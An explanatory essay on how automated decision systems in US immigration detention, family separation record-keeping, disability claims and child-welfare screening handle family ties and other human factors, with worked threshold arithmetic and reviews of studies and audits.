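# Family separation, community ties and other human factors in automated government decisions

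## How automated government decisions work and where human factors enter

Governments use software to help decide whom to detain or investigate, who gets a benefit and which families get support. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks official decisions about people. Some systems apply fixed rules, and the simplest do little more than arithmetic on a form. Others use a statistical model to estimate, from thousands of past cases, how likely a person is to do something. A human factor is a fact about a person's life that counts morally for or against a decision, as dependent children, caregiving and long residence usually do.

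This example applies the real procedure for immigration detention in the United States to an invented man. He has lived in the country for fifteen years and is raising two US-born children with their mother. Police once arrested him for drunk driving. Now officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, arrest him and have 48 hours to decide whether he waits for his hearing at home or in jail. To help them decide, they run the Risk Classification Assessment, a scoring tool that ICE has used nationwide since 2013. It recommends detention without bond.

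In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's workings from more than 1,700 pages that the government released after they sued. ICE (2025) still names the tool as a source of data in its directive on detained parents. The man's situation is not rare. ProPublica found that in the first seven months of Donald Trump's second term, the authorities arrested and detained the parents of at least 11,000 US citizen children.

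### From the record to the signature

Officers first enter the man's identity, immigration history, criminal history and the charges against him into ICE's databases, and the tool fills in many of its fields from those records. Information about his arrest comes from a police database. An officer then asks him a set list of questions, and his answers are the tool's only source of information about his children.

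The next element is the target, the event the system is meant to predict. US regulations allow a detainee's release if the person would not endanger people or property and will probably appear at later hearings, according to the class complaint reproduced in The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020). The tool therefore scores danger and flight risk. A statistical model needs a narrower target, a recorded event such as a missed hearing, because it learns by comparing old files with what happened afterwards.

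The objective function is the quantity that builders set a system to maximise or minimise. For a model that predicts missed hearings, this is usually some measure of prediction error. For ICE's tool, one has to infer it from what the agency corrected. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that ICE judged the tool by how often supervisors departed from its recommendations, and that the designers changed points and cut-offs to lower that rate. In effect, they were minimising disagreement with supervisors, which could fall to zero without any increase in court attendance.

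The score condenses the record into a number. ICE's tool adds points for some facts and subtracts them for others:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x marks whether a fact is present, and each w is the number of points that fact adds. In the tool's first version, the drunk-driving arrest alone added seven points to the man's danger score, even without a conviction. A threshold is the score at which the recommended decision changes. Up to four points meant low danger, five to eleven meant medium, and twelve or more meant high, so the man's danger rating is medium. Suppose his separate flight score is also medium.

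The tool then combines the two levels into a recommendation. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. When both levels were medium, it originally left the decision to a supervisor. By 2015 it recommended detention without bond for the same levels.

In the last step, an officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor's decision that departs from the tool's result is called an override. The complaint alleges that after a change to the tool in 2017, ICE's New York office overrode recommendations to detain in less than one percent of cases. The man gets a basic form notifying him that ICE has decided to detain him. The Intercept (2020) reported that the form leaves out his risk levels and the tool's recommendation. He may wait weeks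 or months to see an immigration judge. The complaint estimates that judges then release about 40 percent of detainees on bond.

### Fixed rules, learned models and what comes out of them

ICE's tool is a fixed-rule system, in which people chose the factors and the points. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind those choices and received nothing that showed where the tool's risk logic came from. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call such systems hand-coded, because somebody writes the decision rules into the software. They distinguish hand-coded systems from learned models, and learned models from general-purpose and agentic systems.

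In a learned model, a computer estimates the weights from past cases, so nobody has to decide how much having a child should count, or even that it should count. If a hand-coded system gives two points for a child, an official chose that number and can be asked to defend it. An agency using a learned model can only reply that parents in past cases were more likely, or less likely, than other people to show up when required.

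A rule that is easy to read can still treat people badly. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule is short and mentions no group, but it may shut out women who were on maternity leave. The software checks only the length of the gap in employment, not the reason for it.

Systems also differ in whether they produce a decision, a recommendation or a ranking. A fully automated system issues the decision itself, as with many speeding fines. A recommendation goes to an official who can in principle reject it. A ranking puts people in order, such as families whom social workers might visit, and the agency works down the list until it runs out of staff. A family's treatment therefore depends on who else is on the list that month.

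Older typologies sort systems roughly by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system which "suggests" might produce a single number or several paragraphs of text, which raise different problems for the official using them. The label can also overstate the official's role. If an official never refuses a recommendation, the effect on the person concerned is the same as if a machine had made the decision.

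### Three roles for one fact

Take the fact "has a child in the country". It can enter the decision about the man in three ways.

A family tie can help predict the outcome the tool is forecasting. In the tool's original scoring, having a child lowered the flight score, presumably on the theory that people with family nearby stay put and come to court. A family tie can also describe a consequence of the decision, since detention takes a father away from two children. The tool handled this separately, by requiring officers to record a "special vulnerability" for anyone with primary responsibility for a child or an elderly person. And it can give the man or his children a claim, meaning a reason they can present to the government and that the government owes them an answer to. This claim doesn't depend on a forecast. It is also more than a measure of harm, because a child whom a devoted aunt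 would take in still has some claim to her father.

These roles often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse, but details such as a child's citizenship or age can separate them. The tool lowered a parent's flight score more for a citizen child than for a child without citizenship. That could be right as a forecast, though Evans and Koulish obtained no data that would settle it, but an undocumented four-year-old misses her father just as much as a citizen child would. Similarly, a citizen son of thirty may tie a parent to the country as firmly as a son of three, but the parent's detention harms the adult son far less.

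If the files showed that parents skip hearings more often than other people because they fear losing their children, a learned model would count having a child in favour of detention rather than against it. The harm to the child, and the claim based on that harm, would be the same as before.

Including family ties in a risk score does not account for how detention would affect the family. Suppose two men each have a ten percent chance of missing a hearing, and only one has children. The ten percent already reflects whatever having children indicates about attendance. If the objective function counts only missed hearings, the system treats the men alike. The effect of detention on the children is then an omitted payoff, a consequence that matters to the decision but is absent from the objective function.

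Koulish and Evans write that the key flight factors in ICE's risk assessment tool at first emphasised length of residence and community ties, and that later versions neutralised the ties and looked to the date of entry instead. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* alleges, on the plaintiffs' side, that the 2017 change then classed longstanding residents as high risks. If this is accurate, a man's fifteen years in the country would have counted first for him and then against him, even though any claim those years gave him had not changed. Homeland security officials had conceded from the start that the tool left out factors an officer should consider, including length of lawful status, arrival as a minor and a lack of ties to the home country.

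Officers ask whether the person is *primarily* responsible for a child. A father who shares the work equally with the mother may honestly answer no, so the vulnerability section may hold nothing about his children. A government can also, without changing the software, stop asking officials to consider parenthood. Common Dreams reports that the revised ICE directive dropped a guideline requiring agents to consider whether someone is a parent when deciding on detention.

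### Rules, standards and discretion

Discretion is legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. How much discretion an official has depends a good deal on whether the law uses rules or standards. A rule attaches a set result to facts that anyone can check, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. A standard names the purpose or the interests at stake and leaves the official to weigh them in each case. The American test for release is a standard, based on "danger" and the likelihood that the person will appear.

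*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) makes much the same distinction from the programmer's perspective. A law with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, unlike a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh. Someone who wants to automate a standard therefore has to replace it with rules, such as ICE's points and thresholds. The standard formally remains in force, but the supervisor's signature is the only point left at which anybody might apply it. Some laws combine the two forms by adding a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule whose effect in a case would be unduly harsh.

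A standard gives officials room to take account of an applicant's sick mother, but also to act on their own assumptions about applicants. Bovens and Zouridis describe both uses of discretion in their history of Dutch student grants. Before computers, officials knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anybody who could afford a car could pay for an education.

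There is still a case for leaving officials some discretion. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on the political scientists Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon to argue that nobody can write instructions for every situation an official will meet, so somebody has to interpret them. Better software may weaken this argument, since it can handle more situations. Their other argument, from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, is that officials differ in moral outlook, and across an agency the strict and the lenient correct one another. This argument is harder to overcome with better software, because a single system applied to everyone removes that variety however capable it is. But the variety also means that similar people get different answers, which the rules were meant to prevent.

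### How discretion moved to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it, or deal with questions and complaints.

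The Dutch student grants office automated its decisions in stages. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store information and print letters. By the early 1980s, the officers who formally assessed applications were in practice pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. After that, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s, students increasingly entered the data themselves.

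Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could ask why the driver had been in a hurry. Afterwards cameras recorded the violation and a central agency sent out the fine. The new law did not permit the reduction that drivers could previously get by proving that a road sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survived automation but moved to designers, legal staff and IT experts, who now decide what a vague term means and which databases to link for every case at once. In the grants system, an administrative court later rejected the way they had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. A designer who misreads a rule can affect everyone it covers, not just the people whose cases a single official handles.

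Bovens and Zouridis do not see the change as simply a loss. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much, which is close to the arrangement at ICE. *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, similarly concludes that moving discretion into technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their thesis to agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

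Their account suggests why human factors can disappear from such agencies' decisions without anyone voting to remove them. Automating one step forces the agency to standardise the steps before it. A template for the decision letter requires fixed categories of case, and those categories determine exactly which information the agency needs. The agency can then design a form that asks for that information and leaves no space for anything else.

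## What the official record has room for

If a form has no space for a fact, people who later rely on the form can't take it into account. In 2018 the US government lost track of which migrant children belonged to which parents, though no score or statistical model was involved. That April the attorney general told prosecutors to charge everyone who crossed the Mexican border illegally, wherever practicable, under a policy known as "zero tolerance". Children cannot stay with a parent in criminal custody, so border officials reclassified them as unaccompanied and transferred them to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the health department. A federal judge then ordered the government to reunite the families, and officials had to work out who belonged with whom.

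In November 2019, the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published *DHS Lacked Technology Needed to Successfully Account for Separated Migrant Families*. The report concluded that the department had carried out the family separation policy without software that could track the families. Nextgov's *IG* (2019) reported the findings, including the watchdog's count of at least 3,000 children separated in six weeks.

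### How agents recorded a family

The Border Patrol arrests people who cross between official ports of entry, and in 2018 its agents recorded them in a system called e3. From October 2015, agents were supposed to give parents and children arrested together a shared "family unit number", according to *Southwest Border* (2020), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Anyone with the number could use it to find the other family members.

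This worked while the family stayed together. But e3 could not split a family unit and keep tracking its members separately. To send a father for prosecution and his daughter to a shelter, an agent had to delete the family unit, then re-enter him as a single adult and her as an unaccompanied child. The deleted link survived in the underlying database, but only the agency's IT specialists could see it there, so the officials responsible for the father or the daughter couldn't look up the record that the two had arrived together.

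An update that spring gave agents 11 codes for the reason behind a separation, but none for zero tolerance. Agents chose "Criminal History" or "Other Reasons" instead and typed an explanation into the case notes. GAO reports that, as a side effect of the update, the family unit number disappeared from agents' screens once they had separated a family. This continued until August 2018.

Some agents in Texas kept their own Excel spreadsheets, which did not connect to e3 or to ICE's system. When the court order came, headquarters staff had to read the notes on every separation filed under the two vague codes. Galvan (2019) reported in *Report finds U.S. lacked technology to properly document separated families* that some parents spent weeks in custody without knowing where their children were.

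Officials knew about the problem beforehand. In November 2017 the Border Patrol had tried a similar policy around El Paso and separated about 280 families. Agents there kept spreadsheets too. At least seven adults had the wrong file number, and the entries for 33 others contained nothing about a separation. The agents asked headquarters to change e3, but headquarters gave the request low priority. On the day the homeland security secretary signed the zero tolerance memo, Border Patrol leaders told agents to use spreadsheets until an upgrade was ready.

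The inspector general found 136 cases in which officials had not properly recorded a family relationship. A wider search of data from October 2017 to February 2019 found another 1,233 children with possible family relationships that border officials had not recorded accurately. Roll Call (2019) gives the combined figure of 1,369, which counts potential relationships rather than proven separations. This uncertainty results from the bad records, which left the inspector general unable to confirm how many families the department had separated or reunited. The department reported reuniting 2,155 children, which took seven months longer than the court had allowed.

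### Missing, blank and unread fields

Facts are easily lost when a record system has no field for them. As of October 2019, the system used at official ports of entry could record that officers had separated a child from a parent, but it could not link their records. As a result, officials had no way to count the separated parents, though they could count the children.

Information can also be lost when a menu lacks the right option. In June 2018 border officials adopted a policy that allowed separation on only a few grounds, including that the parent posed a danger to the child, but the Border Patrol's menu had no option for that reason. Someone reviewing the separations could not reliably tell from the codes alone whether a father was dangerous or had only crossed the border illegally.

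Sometimes the field exists but staff leave it blank. The system used at ports of entry had included a field for "juveniles held separately" since 2015, but officers used it inconsistently. In July 2018, a senior official announced that the ports had separated seven families since early May. DHS OIG's *CBP Separated More Asylum-Seeking Families at Ports of Entry Than Reported* (2020) counted at least 60 in May and June, 35 of them solely because of a parent's earlier immigration violations. In one case, officers kept a 26-year-old Guatemalan mother from her four children for seven weeks. The youngest was five months old and still nursing. Because officers had so often skipped the field, a blank did not show that a family had stayed together, and DHS OIG thought the true number of separated families was probably higher than 60.

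Officers may also leave a field blank because they are following instructions. Border Patrol training materials told new agents that a parent with a criminal record or facing prosecution did not form a "family unit" with the child. An agent who applied this definition would leave out the family unit number for exactly the families the government was about to separate. Headquarters officials told GAO that the wording was an oversight and contradicted the agency's policy.

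The auditors then took 40 of the refugee office's records on separated children and looked for the same children in the Border Patrol's data. In 14 cases agents had never linked the child to a parent, and in another 10 they had recorded the family but not the separation. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but over the nine months it covered, the refugee office recorded 396 separated children and the Border Patrol recorded 180.

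Free text in a record can prompt a closer look at a case, but only if a person or a program reads it at the relevant step. Under ICE's policy, a parent facing deportation could make arrangements for a child, including for the child to leave too, so the officer preparing the deportation had to know about the child. When ICE separated a family already in its custody, officers typed the details into a comments field that the system could not search, and ICE had no guidance instructing the officer handling the deportation to look there. Headquarters kept a spreadsheet of these separations, which listed 38 children over about 14 months, but officers did not have to check it before deporting someone.

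Information can also get lost between agencies. In July 2018 the refugee office added a checkbox for separated children to its system, and the Border Patrol added a matching one that October. A tick in one system did not carry over to the other, so refugee office staff had to enter it by hand, if they noticed a mention of the separation elsewhere in the file.

Adding a field solves only the first of these problems, and later changes went further. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, which run to July 2026, ICE introduced a family module in October 2020 where officers can link relatives and note separations and reunions. Border officials must now enter certain details of a separation before they can submit a child's referral, which makes it harder to leave the field blank. The Border Patrol's system also prints a bold notice on the front page of the arrest record, near the agent's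 signature, so later readers are less likely to miss it. By July 2026, the refugee office said it generally received the information it needed.

These repairs make it possible to find a family after it has been separated and to check whether the policy allowed the stated reason, but they do not make an officer give the family any weight when deciding whether to separate it.

### Reasoning that no screen offers

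Software can leave out reasoning as well as facts. The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work, and examiners in state offices make the first decision on each claim. SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration’s Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) assessed a program, usually called eCAT, that the agency was then introducing in those offices. Every site except the one in Texas had it by May 2011, according to a follow-up SSA OIG audit.

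Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains how eCAT structured examiners' work. Examiners had to use it for initial decisions. Its screens took them through the five steps prescribed by regulation, in which they determined whether the claimant was working, whether the impairment was severe, whether it met the criteria in the agency's list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant could still do their past work, and whether they could adjust to other work. Examiners filled in the required fields, and the program assembled the answers into a Disability Determination Explanation, the agency's official account of its reasons.

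At the last step, examiners consult a set of rules that combine physical capacity with age, education and work experience. Some of these rules can "direct" a determination, meaning the rule alone settles whether the person counts as disabled. Others serve only as a "framework", so the examiner must also support the result in another way, for instance by naming occupations with enough jobs that the claimant could do. Rule 204.00 applies to people whose impairments limit them in ways other than physical strength. Talbert writes that with version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency made it impossible for examiners to use this rule to direct a determination. The agency reconfigured the software and left the regulation as it was.

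This change is easy to defend. Under Social Security Administration guidance (2024), Rule 204.00 can never direct a determination, and Talbert describes the change as a guard against examiners inadvertently using the rule that way. The software therefore seems to have blocked a mistake, and it may have helped some claimants. Someone with severe depression and a strong back, for example, has good reason to want an examiner to look beyond a rule built around physical capacity.

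But the agency could close off a lawful line of reasoning in the same way, and Talbert worries that a court would not notice. A judge reviewing a case reads the explanation that the software helped to produce, which may contain some trace of an argument the examiner considered and rejected. If the argument never appeared on a screen, there is no trace, and the judge can't tell whether the examiner thought it irrelevant or never had the chance to consider it. The claimant can't challenge the examiner's reasons for rejecting it either, because there were none.

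Talbert proposes that agencies disclose the design features that shape decisions and consider public notice and comment for changes that substantially alter the reasoning available or the results. The proposal would apply only to systems that officials must use, whose design limits lawful reasoning across many cases, and whose output becomes part of the record that courts review.

The argument has limits. The gap matters most for claimants who never appeal, because an administrative law judge hears a disability appeal afresh and is not confined to the examiner's screens. The explanation also has a free-text space, where Social Security Administration's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) instructs examiners to describe how they used their judgement to resolve an issue. An examiner can write down a point that the screens omit, though a tired examiner with a long queue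 is less likely to think of it unprompted. Structured screens also have benefits; the follow-up audit by SSA OIG credited eCAT with better documented determinations.

The agency has since moved to another program, the Disability Case Processing System. The Social Security Administration's *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026), from the agency's manual for October 2026, refers to childhood claims "previously processed" in eCAT. The new program lacks some of eCAT's structure. eCAT had a dedicated part of the explanation where examiners documented whether a claimant's skills would transfer to another job. An archived notice from the Social Security Administration told users of the new program to put this in a general case note. Under the current instructions, examiners send a case note to the official explanation if it is material to the decision, and otherwise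 to a separate worksheet. If an examiner wrongly judges a note immaterial, a reviewer who reads only the explanation won't see it.

### The case for recording less

Many families would rather the government knew less about them, and a 2018 agreement shows one reason why. In April of that year, the homeland security and health departments agreed on a process for checking people who offered to take in an unaccompanied child. The refugee office would collect fingerprints from these sponsors and every adult in their households, and ICE would use them to report on immigration and criminal history. The checks were meant to help the refugee office choose safe homes. But an undocumented aunt who offered to take in her niece would be identifying every adult in her household to ICE, which could deport them. If she didn't come forward, her niece might wait longer in a shelter. According to GAO, Congress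 generally restricted the homeland security department in February 2019 from using information obtained this way to start enforcement against potential sponsors.

This objection is much weaker against recording the link between a parent and child whom the government itself arrested and separated. Deleting the family unit in e3 hid that link from the officials who needed it to reunite the family, and it gave the family no privacy because the data remained in the database. A shared number would have been enough to preserve the link, without relatives' addresses or immigration status.

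Some of the more intrusive details in a record protect the child. GAO found one case in which the father's arrest record included a conviction for sexually assaulting a 12-year-old, but his child's record included no reason for the separation and no mention of his history. The refugee office needs this information before it decides where the child will live.

Rules about who may use the data, and for what, can therefore do more than leaving fields out. But they are also easier to undo, because a later legislature can lift a restriction and the fingerprints will still be on file. The repairs since 2018 make these rules more important. According to GAO, authorised users can now view certain data from several immigration agencies through a single portal. A search that helps a shelter find a girl's father could also help an officer find and arrest him.

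The objection is strongest for relatives who have not been arrested and have not asked the government for anything. A father might want officials to know that his sister could look after his children, or he might prefer to keep her name out of the file. If he can choose, some fields will stay blank for good reason, and officials should not treat a blank field as evidence that the children have no relative who could look after them.

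## What the objective function counts and what it leaves out

A complete record of his children won't help a father in ICE custody if the objective function doesn't count the harm to them (an omitted payoff). Whether the omission changes the decision about him depends on his risk and on where the threshold lies.

### Deriving the threshold

The threshold comes from comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that the man misses his hearing if officers release him, and C the harm if he does. Releasing him then carries an expected harm of p × C. Detaining him costs D, and for simplicity assume that detention always prevents the missed hearing. Detention is the better choice when

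p × C > D

Dividing both sides by C gives p > D/C, so the threshold is D/C. Anyone who picks a threshold therefore sets the ratio between the two costs, even if they never write either one down.

Suppose C is 100 and D is 20, though only their ratio matters. The threshold is 20/100, or 0.20. If the man's risk is 0.30, releasing him carries an expected harm of 30. That is more than 20, so the rule recommends detention.

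So far D covers only the costs that the agency counts, such as the bed and the guards. Let h be the harm that detention does to the man's family, and set it at 25. The rule becomes

p × C > D + h

and the threshold rises to 45/100, or 0.45. The man's risk is still 0.30, which is now below the threshold, so officers should release him.

| Risk of a missed hearing | Expected harm of release | Result if detention costs 20 | Result if detention costs 45 |
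|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | Release | Release |
| 0.30 | 30 | Detain | Release |
| 0.60 | 60 | Detain | Detain |

Leaving out h changes the result only for people whose risk lies between the two thresholds, and better forecasting does not help them. Even if a model could establish the man's risk as exactly 0.30, he would still be detained, at a total cost of 45, to avoid an expected harm of 30.

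Even if an agency sets D with families in mind, an average can't replace facts about the individual case. Suppose half of all detainees have children, and the agency adds the average family harm, 12.5, to everyone's D. The threshold is then 0.325 for everybody. The agency jails a father with a risk of 0.40, although his own threshold should be 0.45, and releases a man with no family and a risk of 0.30, although his should be 0.20.

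The formula also limits how much harm to the family can affect the decision. Adding h raises the threshold by h/C, so the shift is smaller when the feared event is graver. If C were 1,000, the same harm to the family would raise the threshold by only 0.025. The value of h can also be negative. If the man beats his children, his absence may do them good, and the threshold should fall. Setting a value for h is difficult, but leaving it out sets it to zero for every family.

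### When a judge only seems to be wrong

The same omission can distort a comparison between a person and a machine. Economists use "payoff" for anything a decision-maker stands to gain or lose. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) defines omitted-payoff bias as the error of assessing decisions by one payoff when the people who made them also cared about other payoffs.

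Suppose a judge has room to jail only one of two defendants, a mother with a 0.30 risk of missing court or a man with no family and a risk of 0.28. The judge jails the man. A model that minimises missed hearings would jail the mother, and the costs it counts would total 48, slightly less than the judge's 50. Including the harm of 25 to the mother's family raises the model's total to 73, while the judge's stays at 50.

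Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 750,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, based on age, current charge and criminal record.

The researchers could not compare the model with the judges directly, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They let the model pick the riskiest of them to jail, until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge, and then compared missed court dates. Since the lenient and stricter judges had received similar cases, any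 difference had to come from the choice of whom to jail.

In one simulation, using the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Crime here includes failure to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) reported similar results from national data in the working-paper version.

The researchers tested whether the judges had accepted more missed hearings in order to prevent violent crime or to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic defendants. Neither aim could explain the judges' results. Every category of crime, including violent crime, fell under the model's choices, and the gains remained when the researchers required the rule to reduce racial disparities as well.

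They couldn't check for concern about families in this way, because arrest and court records don't show what happens to a defendant's children. They did train a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and the results suggest that much of what judges did was inconsistency, a reaction to noise, meaning details that had no bearing on risk but were treated as informative. This weakens the idea that judges were quietly being merciful but doesn't refute it, because a judge who released a father whose daughter was crying in the courtroom would also appear to be reacting to noise if the only outcome measured was whether the father returned to court.

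The 41.9 percent fall in jailing described in the study would also let many parents go home, although this benefit is not included in the model's objective. An agency that wants to limit family separation may therefore do better by combining a more accurate forecast with a higher threshold for jailing than by leaving every decision to its judges.

### A model that predicts family separation

The formula used in detention decisions may leave out the harm of separating a family, while one of the best-known child welfare tools predicts whether a family will be separated.

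Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody calls the county's hotline to report that a child is being neglected, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. To inform that decision, the tool uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and other county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of reports of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score.

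*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the tool, which predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years. The researchers took reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated and noted whether each child was later removed. They then used a statistical procedure to choose 126 predictors and their weights, maximizing the chance that a randomly chosen child who was removed would score higher than one who stayed at home. That chance was about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

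This objective function has no term for how a removal affects a child. Suppose a judge removes one child from a violent stepfather and another from parents who have lost their flat and whom the agency can't house. The training data counts both cases as removals, and the model does well if it gives both children high scores. The model can't distinguish removals that protected a child from removals that a month's rent would have prevented.

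The county's software labels a report "high-risk" if any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The label makes an investigation the default, but a supervisor can override it. When the county introduced the rule, supervisors had to justify overrides in writing, and about 24 percent of all reports qualified as high-risk.

Vaithianathan and colleagues chose court orders as their target because an order seemed a firmer sign of danger than another phone call. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but this gave high scores to children in custody disputes, whose relatives kept calling about the same issue. It also overrepresented Black children, since the first call is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Actual maltreatment would be a better target than court orders or repeat reports, but nobody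 has a reliable record of it.

They also conceded that a model trained on removals may predict how the system responds to a family rather than how much danger the child is in. The county replies in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) that a judge decides on removal and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because the judge, though independent, rules on cases that the agency chose to bring, largely on evidence that its staff collected.

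Hospital records provide a better test of the scores because doctors don't work for the agency. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children with a high-risk report as for other reported children. They used cancer as a control because neglect doesn't cause it, so a link between cancer and the scores would suggest that high scores only identify families who use the hospital a lot. Among all children, the link was weak enough to be due to chance. But among children who weren't Black, the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, a statistically significant difference. The link with injuries was also weaker for Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.41, compared with 1.89 for children who weren't Black. The scores therefore contain information about harm, but less for Black children, whom the county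 investigated most often.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this problem more generally in *The Inversion Problem*, writing that algorithms often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". Allegheny County's own language can blur the two. Its Department of Human Services' current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. Someone who reads a score of 20 that way may not realise that it forecasts what a court will do, or that fewer than half of the children with the top score are removed.

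### Choices that accuracy could not settle

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports the results of a 2023 audit of the tool, which researchers conducted with data and model weights the county gave them. The ACLU is a critic of such tools, and the county had not responded to its requests for comment by publication. But in much of the audit, the researchers evaluated the developers' choices using the developers' own measure of performance.

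One choice was to show screeners a single result for a whole household, based on the child with the highest score. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. If a report concerns the five-year-old, the county's policy still labels the family high-risk because of the teenager's score. In the data, this policy labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size, so larger families don't explain the gap.

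The auditors then retrained the model without some of its more troubling predictors. When they removed juvenile probation records, the developers' performance measure fell from 0.739 to 0.737. They also removed behavioural health records and the markers for whether a relative has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. With all of these removed, performance fell by less than 0.01.

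The "ever" markers are permanent. A mother who spent a night in jail at nineteen can't remove hers, whatever kind of parent she has become. The behavioural health records come from public services, so a father who gets treatment through a public clinic may have a higher score than one who pays a private therapist. Some people in the data who matched on every other factor had scores up to three points apart because of such a record. The objective function included none of these effects on families. If it had, the developers could have avoided many of them with almost no loss of accuracy, since several models predicted removal about equally well.

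The audit's racial findings and the county's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The audit shows that the labels disproportionately affect Black households. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues that compared Black and white children before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals among families under investigation shrank from 4.3 to 1.2 points. These figures suggest that screeners treated Black families even more unequally before they had the tool.

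The county still uses the tool. The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported in 2023 that federal lawyers were looking into the tool because of concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reported that the inquiry had led to no public findings by July 2026. Meanwhile, the federal health department was offering $6 million for states and tribes to pilot predictive tools in child welfare, including at the hotline stage.

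### Can the wrong target still help children?

A randomised trial suggests that it can. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a closely related tool in a large Colorado county. It also predicted removal within two years and gave scores from 1 to 20. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could look up the score for a randomly selected group of roughly half the households, and saw no score for the rest. Grimon and Mills followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records.

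Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for injury by 0.03 per child, or 21 percent, from an average of 0.17 in the control group. This result is only suggestive, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent reduction in a January 2025 draft and have since revised it. A broader index of harm, which combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference between children the agency removed during the trial and children it didn't.

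The number of investigations stayed the same, and workers didn't simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers from digging through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller was describing and what had recently changed at home. A worker might also judge that another visit would do little for a child with a score of 20 if an investigator had seen the child a month earlier. Workers can consider how much a visit would reduce a child's risk, while the model predicts only the level of risk. On this account, the tool helped partly because workers didn't base their decisions on predicted risk alone.

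The trial's main measures were hospital visits, which also leave out a child's distress at being interviewed by a stranger or sent to live with one. Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on removals, but they warn against reading much into that. Only about two percent of the children were removed, and the trial had roughly a one in five chance of detecting even a 15 percent change. So there is decent evidence that such a tool can prevent some injuries to children, but this trial provides hardly any on whether it separates more families or fewer.

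### New York's 279 variables

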